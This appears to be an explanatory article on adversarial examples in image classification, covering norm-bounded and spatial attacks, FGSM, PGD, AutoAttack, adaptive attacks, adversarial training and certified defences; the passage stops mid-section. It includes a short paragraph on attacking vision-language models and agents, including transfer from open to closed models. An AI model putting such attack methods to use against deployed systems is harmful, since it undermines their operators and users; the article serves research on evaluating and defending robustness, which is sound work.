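# Norm-bounded (sensitivity-based) and unrestricted adversarial examples in image classification

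## What counts as a norm-bounded attack, and what counts as an unrestricted one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bicycle". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. They are accurate on ordinary pictures but can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker can change the pixels by an amount too small to notice, or change the picture visibly while keeping its subject obvious.

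An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a panda that it had labeled correctly by adding invisible noise, which raises or lowers every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a change of .007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces an image made by this method, in which the model mistook a panda for a gibbon.

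Instead of adding noise, the attacker could tilt the photograph and slide it a little to one side. A viewer can see that the picture has moved but will still call it a panda. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes. They searched many combinations of rotation and shift for a harmful one for each photograph, and this cut a classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31%.

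The noise is a norm-bounded attack, and most researchers would call the tilt an unrestricted one. Both terms have exact definitions, but they don't separate attacks neatly into two groups.

### Pixels, norms and budgets

A computer represents a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 1,024 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour picture has three such numbers per pixel. A classifier turns the list into a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The loss measures how badly the model does on a picture with a known label, and training adjusts the model to lower it. An attacker can instead change the picture to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes, so the attacker can use it to choose changes that push the picture towards a wrong answer.

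A norm measures the size of a pixel change. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) defines three: L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, for example, no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

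The true label is the class that people agree an image shows. Papers call the source of this label the labelling oracle. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) define the oracle as a function O that maps every possible image to its true label, or to a "garbage class", ⊥, if people cannot label it. In experiments, a panel of human judges acts as the oracle.

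### The broad definition and the bounded one

Write f(x) for the model's answer on picture x. In the broadest definition that Tramèr and colleagues consider, an adversarial example is any picture x′ that someone has created so that

f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

Under this definition, an input is adversarial whenever the model's answer differs from the true label. There need not be an original picture, and there is no limit on the change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses an equally broad definition and stresses that an example is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever the picture is like. Meaningless static would always count as adversarial, because the oracle labels it ⊥ (no class) and a classifier never gives that answer. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the classifier to agree with the oracle only on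 inputs that have a class label.

This definition is hard to use. A program can compute f millions of times in search of a wrong answer, but finding O(x′) for each new picture takes a person. Most research therefore works with a narrower definition. Start from a picture x that the model classifies correctly, so that O(x) = f(x) = y. In Tramèr and colleagues' formal version, a sensitivity adversarial example with budget ε is a picture x′ such that

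f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The oracle no longer has to look at x′, so a computer can check both conditions alone. It also becomes possible to define a score for a whole model, the robust error:

L_ε(f) = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ].

The term inside the brackets is 1 if at least one change Δ within the budget produces a wrong answer, and 0 if none does. E averages this term over pictures from the data. One minus the robust error is the robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can try every Δ, so researchers run one particular attack and count its successes. Gilmer and colleagues warn that the resulting figure may overstate the model's robustness. Certified robustness avoids this problem by requiring a proof that no change within the stated set alters the model's answer on an image.

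The norm-bounded definition assumes that every change within the budget keeps the true label, so that O(x′) = O(x). This is uncontroversial for a change of .007, but it can fail for larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and showed that random noise with the same norm leaves the goldfinch clearly visible. If the budget were that large, a model that labeled the altered photograph "pineapple" would be right, but the definition would count it as fooled. A model that still answered "goldfinch" would count as robust, even though it had missed a change in the true label. An input that causes this opposite kind of mistake is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

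A distance measure aligned with the oracle would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if, for every picture, all pictures with the same label lie closer than any picture with a different label. With such a distance, one could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Any norm that researchers can write down today therefore only roughly approximates human judgement.

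### What a one-pixel shift does to a norm

The assumption concerns pictures inside the budget, but many pictures outside it would also be hard for people to tell from the original. Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures can look alike without being close in a norm, although pictures that are close enough in a norm do look alike.

Moving an edge by a single pixel can far exceed a norm budget. In a 32 by 32 grey-scale image whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black and leaves the rest unchanged. Each of those 32 pixels changes by the full range, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. The L2 norm is the square root of 32, or about 5.7. If an attacker instead left the edge alone and changed all 1,024 pixels by exactly 8/255, the L2 norm would be only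 about 1.0.

| Norm | Edge moved by one pixel | Every pixel changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.031 |
| L2 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| L1 | 32 | 32 |
| L0 | 32 | 1,024 |

The shift is far larger than the noise by L-infinity, the same size by L1, and far smaller by L0. The choice of norm therefore determines which of two barely visible changes an attacker may make. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes more generally that no single norm of this family accounts for human judgements of similarity. The half-and-half picture also makes L0 look better than it is, because the picture has only one edge. Photographs have edges and texture nearly everywhere, and Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images a one-pixel shift is large in any of these norms.

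### What the attacker may submit

Security researchers call a full statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change a threat model. Gilmer and colleagues divide it into several parts. One is the attacker's goal, which may be a specific wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Another is the attacker's knowledge, which may cover everything about the model (a white-box attack) or be limited to the answers it gives to submitted images (a black-box attack). A third is whether the defender must commit to a model before the attacker acts. Norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks differ in the set of inputs open to the attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call the action space. They describe five such spaces.

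| Action space | Starting picture | What the submitted input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random one from the data | People cannot tell it from the starting picture | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random one from the data | It still has the same content, such as the same person | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
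| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice, or none | It looks like a real input to a person | A disguise that must also get past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | It carries a certain content, such as a cat, though any cat will do | An advertisement sent as an image in spam email |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

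Norm-bounded attacks come closest to the first row, but the fit is poor. In well over fifty papers on defences, Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may add any change with a norm up to ε. A small enough change is impossible to see, but the rules also forbid changes that are just as hard to see, such as the one-pixel shift. A larger ε does not help, because the pictures at exactly that distance include some that look plainly different from the original and some that a viewer needs a long time to tell apart from it. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, and a norm measures neither.

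A spatial attack, which only rotates and translates the image within a stated range, fits best in the second row. The attacker starts from a given image, and the viewer may well notice the tilt, but the image must still show a panda. With the smallest rotations and translations, the attack would also fit in the first row.

Other attackers need no starting picture. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) use the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can add graffiti or stickers to an existing sign, while an unrestricted attacker can make a new, smaller sign with a different font, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign. Such a sign is a content-constrained input, and it is close to a non-suspicious one because Song and colleagues also want their pictures to look realistic. In *Adaptive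 Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) do not require realism and accept any picture with a recognisable class.

Dunn and colleagues also measured how far such pictures lie from the training data. They generated digits in the style of MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and compared ten of them with every training image. The smallest distances they found were 508 in L0, 3.28 in L2 and 0.838 in L-infinity. They report that typical norm-bounded attacks on MNIST change an image by less than 40 in L0, about 1.5 in L2 or about 0.1 in L-infinity.

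The last row of the table fits neither kind of attack. The only restriction on an unrestricted attack is that its image must still have a clear true label, because otherwise nobody could establish that the model's answer is wrong.

### Two senses of "unrestricted"

The word "unrestricted" acquired its strict sense in 2018. Song and colleagues limited the broad definition to pictures that look legitimate to people, so an unrestricted adversarial example is any such picture on which the oracle and the classifier disagree. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) built a contest on the same idea, with human judges who must agree unanimously on what a submitted picture shows. The paper lists small pixel changes, rotations and translations, and guess-and-check as ways of producing such examples. Under this definition, norm-bounded examples are a subset of unrestricted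 ones, as Song and colleagues state, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate groups.

Many later papers use "unrestricted" loosely, for any attack not bounded by a pixel norm. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) does not require an unrestricted example to stay within a strict geometric distance of the original image, but does require it to keep that image's meaning, so its definition assumes there is an original. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) repeats Song and colleagues' definition and applies it to rotations, altered textures and wholly synthetic images.

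Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise this imprecision in *SCOOTER* and offer a tighter definition. The attacker starts with a picture that has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly, then applies a transformation that no pixel norm characterises. People must still give the picture the same label, the model must misclassify it, and the change must be barely noticeable to people. To test this last condition, human raters score how modified each picture looks. The average score for the attacked pictures must stay within a tolerance Δ of the average for the originals, and the study sets Δ to 0.2. An attack may still obey a norm in an image generator's compressed representation, because such a limit does not bound the change in pixels.

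The definitions classify some images differently. Song and colleagues introduced the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for images they had generated from scratch. Fazlija and colleagues' definition excludes those images because, for simplicity, it leaves out anything without a reference picture. A panda photograph with invisible noise meets Song and colleagues' definition but not Fazlija and colleagues'. A panda photograph rotated by 30 degrees, leaving black corners, might well pass as legitimate, but raters would surely notice that someone had modified it.

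No pixel norm limits the rotation attack of Engstrom and colleagues, but a stated range does, so it is unrestricted only in a loose sense. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle of at most 30 degrees and two shifts of at most about 10% of the image size. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can adjust all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, though each only slightly. "Spatial attack" is a safer name than "unrestricted attack" because a model that withstood every rotation and shift in the range could still fail on most of what Brown and colleagues would let an attacker submit.

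### What "sensitivity-based" means

The term "sensitivity-based" was introduced to mark a contrast with invariance, though people often use it to mean "norm-bounded". In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. In the paper's terms, a nuisance perturbation, such as a translation, keeps the true label, and a semantic perturbation changes it.

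*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) still called the usual kind of adversarial example "perturbation-based". Tramèr and colleagues (2020) called it "sensitivity-based" instead, as the counterpart of "invariance-based". They first apply the term to any input made by perturbing a test image so that the model's output changes, then introduce a norm as the customary way to constrain the attacker. Rotating a picture of a panda until the classifier no longer answers "panda" fits the general description. The rotation changes the answer but nothing relevant to the task, so the model is too sensitive to rotation, just as it is too sensitive to noise.

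"Norm-bounded", "spatial" and "unrestricted" therefore describe which images the attacker may submit, while "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based" describe whether the model reacts too much or too little to a change in the image. Any term from the first group can be combined with either term from the second. Noise within 8/255 that causes a misclassification is norm-bounded and sensitivity-based. A rotation that causes one is also sensitivity-based, but it is not norm-bounded. The invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues are norm-bounded too.

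Whether an error shows too much sensitivity or too much invariance also depends on the reference image, as Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2018. Suppose people read an image as a 5 and the model classifies it as a 3. Compared with another 5 that the model classifies correctly, the model looks too sensitive, because its output changed while the true label stayed the same. If the reference is instead a correctly classified 3, the model looks too invariant, because its output stayed the same when the true label changed. A norm budget limits the choice of reference to images within the budget. An image generated from scratch comes with no reference, so its error can't be assigned to either kind until somebody chooses one.

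## How do norm-bounded attacks work, and how well do classifiers withstand them?

A norm-bounded attacker starts from a given picture, so the attack is a search among all the pictures within the budget for one that the model gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran such searches on deep networks and found that they reliably succeeded. They chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network return it, by minimising

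c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where every pixel of x + r had to stay between 0 and 1. The constant c sets how heavily a large change counts against the attacker. The search method was L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm.

On ImageNet photographs, people could not see the changes. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can prepare a picture on one model and use it against another. Random noise did far less damage, because it almost never changes a picture in the particular directions that the attack uses. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it got none of the adversarial digits right.

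### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered an explanation for these directions and a way to find them with much less computation. The explanation starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A high score means one class and a low score means the other.

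Suppose an attacker adds a change η in which no entry exceeds ε in size. The score then moves by w·η, the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. Each product is largest when ηᵢ equals ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, and its value is then ε|wᵢ|. The worst change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

the budget times the L1 norm of the weights.

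A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. If every weight in a linear classifier has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314), changing one value can move the score by about 0.0003. Changing all of them can move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the score would typically move by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. Both changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far.

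With more pixels of the same weight, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to their number n, while the random shift grows only with √n. The score on an unaltered image is also a sum of n terms, so a large n alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. The attack changes the model's answer only if the shift exceeds the margin by which the right class leads. One linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits attacked with an L-infinity budget of 0.25.

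A deep network is not linear, but close to a given picture its loss J behaves roughly like a linear function:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x).

The gradient ∇J(x) now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the attack

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient, which takes about as long to compute as a training step. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily.

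*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which designers intend because it makes training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it. Many networks divide the space of pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so the explanation, taken literally, requires a picture and its FGSM version to lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crossed significantly more boundaries than a random direction did.

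This result counts against linearity as the cause of adversarial examples. A rival explanation is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. FGSM can work even if linearity is not the cause, because it requires only that a step along the sign of the gradient raise the loss enough. But if the network is strongly nonlinear along that step, the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor indicator of how to raise the loss, and an attacker should do better by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

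### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does exactly that. For an L-infinity budget ε and a step size α, it works as follows.

1. Start from a random picture within the budget around the original x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Check each pixel value. If it is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from black to white, set it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
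4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random pictures, and count the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong answer.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the projection and L is the loss. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.

With a budget of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 103, the step size is 2 and each gradient step brightens it, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. With an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change until its Euclidean length is at most ε.

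Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks with more steps fooled their network more often. They trained the network to resist attacks and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with an attack budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty.

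### Why following the gradient is usually enough

PGD could in principle get stuck. The loss, as a function of the 3,072 pixel values, has many separate peaks, and an attack that always moves uphill stops at a nearby one, even though a much higher peak might lie elsewhere within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues looked for such peaks by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended about as far apart as one would expect of random points within the budget, and in nearly perpendicular directions from one another. But the loss at these endpoints was very similar, with no extreme outliers. If nearly all the peaks that PGD can find are about equally high, it matters little which one an attacker reaches.

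From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, would do much better than PGD. They didn't prove this, and acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Later tests of their own CIFAR-10 network support the conjecture fairly well. In 2020, a combination of four attacks lowered the network's robust accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.04%. The same combination gave very different results for many other defences.

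### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to a defence

The four-part test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test that did not depend on how carefully each research team tuned its own attack. For instance, PGD needs a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust.

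The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make PGD fail. It equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When p is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this by accident. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

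Croce and Hein's remedy was a loss that such rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z is the list of class scores and y the correct class, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the value, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The value becomes positive when the model gives a wrong answer.

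They also built Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a version of DLR that targets nine wrong labels in turn. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake. Gradient masking cannot stop Square Attack because it uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

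Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. One MNIST defence fell from a published 64.25% to zero. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under Auto-PGD with DLR, so testing it with only the first attack would have greatly overstated its robustness.

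*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for norm-bounded robustness. But AutoAttack uses the same settings against every defence, while a real attacker can study a defence first and design an attack for it, known as an adaptive attack. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classifying, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent. If a defence adds random noise, a single gradient may be misleading, so the attacker can average many. Croce and Hein averaged twenty gradients for randomised defences, and lowered the published scores by more than 10 points in seven of nine cases.

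An attack that does not suit the defence can give inconsistent results. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested classifiers that add noise to a picture before they process it. One scored 44% under Auto-PGD but 56% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and counts the worst outcome for each picture, so the AutoAttack score could not be higher if both tests had used the same pictures and settings. The 56% is therefore not good evidence of robustness.

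Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, matter because a defender usually has to commit to a model before the attacker acts. Withstanding older attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand a new one designed against it. According to a widely used 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers should run adaptive attacks, use several different kinds and verify that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow this advice could overestimate the robustness of their defences. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

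### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best under such tests is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, and E is an average over labelled pictures. The inner part is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero for every picture, no attack within the budget would succeed.

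Adversarial training runs PGD against the current model on each batch of training images, then updates the model to classify the attacked images correctly. The attacks therefore change as the model learns. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attacked images as fixed during each update, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

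For a two-class linear model, the inner part has an exact solution, which follows from the linear argument. Write the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1, and let b be a constant that the model adds to its score. The worst-case loss is then

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The attack reduces the model's lead by ε‖w‖₁, so to withstand it the model must classify each picture correctly by more than that amount, which is 0.96 in the example with 3,072 inputs. Training can achieve this by increasing the lead or shrinking the weights.

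Training a network on weak attacks gives it little protection against stronger ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained a network on FGSM pictures and reduced its error rate on such pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the linear argument, since random noise barely changes the score. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM pictures learned to handle only that narrow set of changes and had no robustness to PGD.

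Training against PGD with seven attack steps per update, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. It also needs larger networks, because the model must give the same answer throughout a region around each picture. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way, some returned the same class for every picture, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

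### Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may always exist, while a proof gives a lower limit. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy for an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. No future attack within that budget can therefore lower the measured figure by more than 0.64 points.

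Such exact proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Randomized smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues for L2 budgets, avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify a picture x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy picture, and repeats this many times. g(x) is the label that f outputs most often.

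Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose L2 norm is less than

R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof relies on the large overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of a slightly altered picture. An attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The shift does the most damage if f separates the classes by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability of the leading label falls only from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and that of the runner-up rises only from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two probabilities become equal when ‖δ‖ reaches R.

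Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius formula can be simplified to the more conservative R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58, which covers the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. The same radius covers only small L-infinity perturbations. If all 3,072 values in an image change by the same amount, each can change by less than about 2.7/255 before the L2 norm reaches 0.58. Covering the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 would require a radius of about 1.74.

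A larger σ extends the radius but also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p_A. The method also takes more computation, because p_A can't be calculated exactly for a deep network. The program instead estimates a lower bound from a large sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the radius at that confidence is at most about 3.8σ. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

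### Where robust accuracy stands

Without a defence, a classifier's accuracy under attack is often close to zero. Yagoda and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common modern type of network, that classified 97.88% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 44.01%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

The best defended models withstand attacks far better but have lower clean accuracy, which is the share of unattacked test pictures that a model classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model in each ranking. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

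| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method for modifying a network after training. In July 2026, Bunzel found no models on the leaderboard from after 2024, so the figures may understate what is now possible.

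Classifiers have nevertheless become much more robust. In Croce and Hein's 2020 test, the best model had a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10, and the only ImageNet model they tested at 4/255 had 27.6%. More data, larger networks and more computation have all helped, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) have studied how far such scaling can go. An attacker can still fool the leading CIFAR-10 model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The proportion is about the same for the leading ImageNet model, although the attacker's budget is half as large.

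The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy robust models lose, because the two models often differ in design as well. Bunzel therefore also compared the 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same basic design, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with a direct match. Leading robust models tend to lose less, but no robust model in any of the four rankings reaches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

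The figures also depend heavily on the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller CIFAR-10 network, trained on ten-step PGD attacks, had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a program would score by giving every picture the same label.

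Vision-language models, which take a picture and text and reply in words, are harder to place on this scale. RobustBench ranks classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but for free-text replies the experimenter must first decide which ones count as wrong. The same attacks still apply, because these models also process the picture with a neural network. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that adversarially training only the image-reading part of CLIP, a network used in many open vision-language models, made the larger models built on it more robust without retraining them. *Auto-ART* mentions a study of agents built on vision-language models, which found systematic weaknesses in how they locate things in pictures and use software tools under attack. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for the leading commercial models. They can only submit pictures and observe the replies, or prepare an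 attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. A model that withstands these weaker tests might still fail a full AutoAttack evaluation.

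## How do small rotations and translations fool a classifier?

A spatial attacker controls only the rotation angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift, so a program can try hundreds of combinations on every image. On CIFAR-10, this search fooled an ordinary classifier almost every time.

Engstrom and colleagues reported this result in 2017 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2019. Fawzi and Frossard had already found in *Manitest* (2015) that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks, and Engstrom and colleagues credit them with the observation.

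### Measuring the smallest harmful transformation

Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer. To compare rotations with shifts, they needed a common measure of size, and the L2 norm of the pixel change does not work well for this. Once a small object on a black background has moved far enough not to overlap its old position, moving it further or turning it round adds nothing to the norm. They therefore treated each transformation as a gradual change and added up the small L2 changes along the way. The size d(τ) of a transformation τ is the length of the shortest such path from the original picture x. The invariance score of the picture is

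min over τ of d(τ) / ‖x‖, subject to f(x_τ) ≠ f(x),

where x_τ is the transformed picture. A higher score means that an attacker must transform the picture more to change the answer. The search program starts from the original picture, works outwards through a grid of settings in order of distance, and stops at the first one that changes the answer.

On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard compared networks with one, two and three layers. The third layer lowered the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score sharply, so two classifiers of similar accuracy can differ a lot in invariance. Even with three layers, for pictures with an average score or less, a viewer could hardly tell the original from the transformed version that fooled the network.

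The training data also affected invariance. Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the MNIST training set of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The machine's invariance score rose by about half and overtook that of a neural network trained without such digits.

These scores can rank classifiers, but a score of 1.5 does not correspond to any particular angle or number of pixels. Engstrom and colleagues instead chose a fixed range of rotations and shifts and measured each classifier's robust accuracy within it.

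### The transformation and the three attacks

Take the centre of the picture as the point (0, 0). The attacker rotates the picture about this point by an angle θ, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv.

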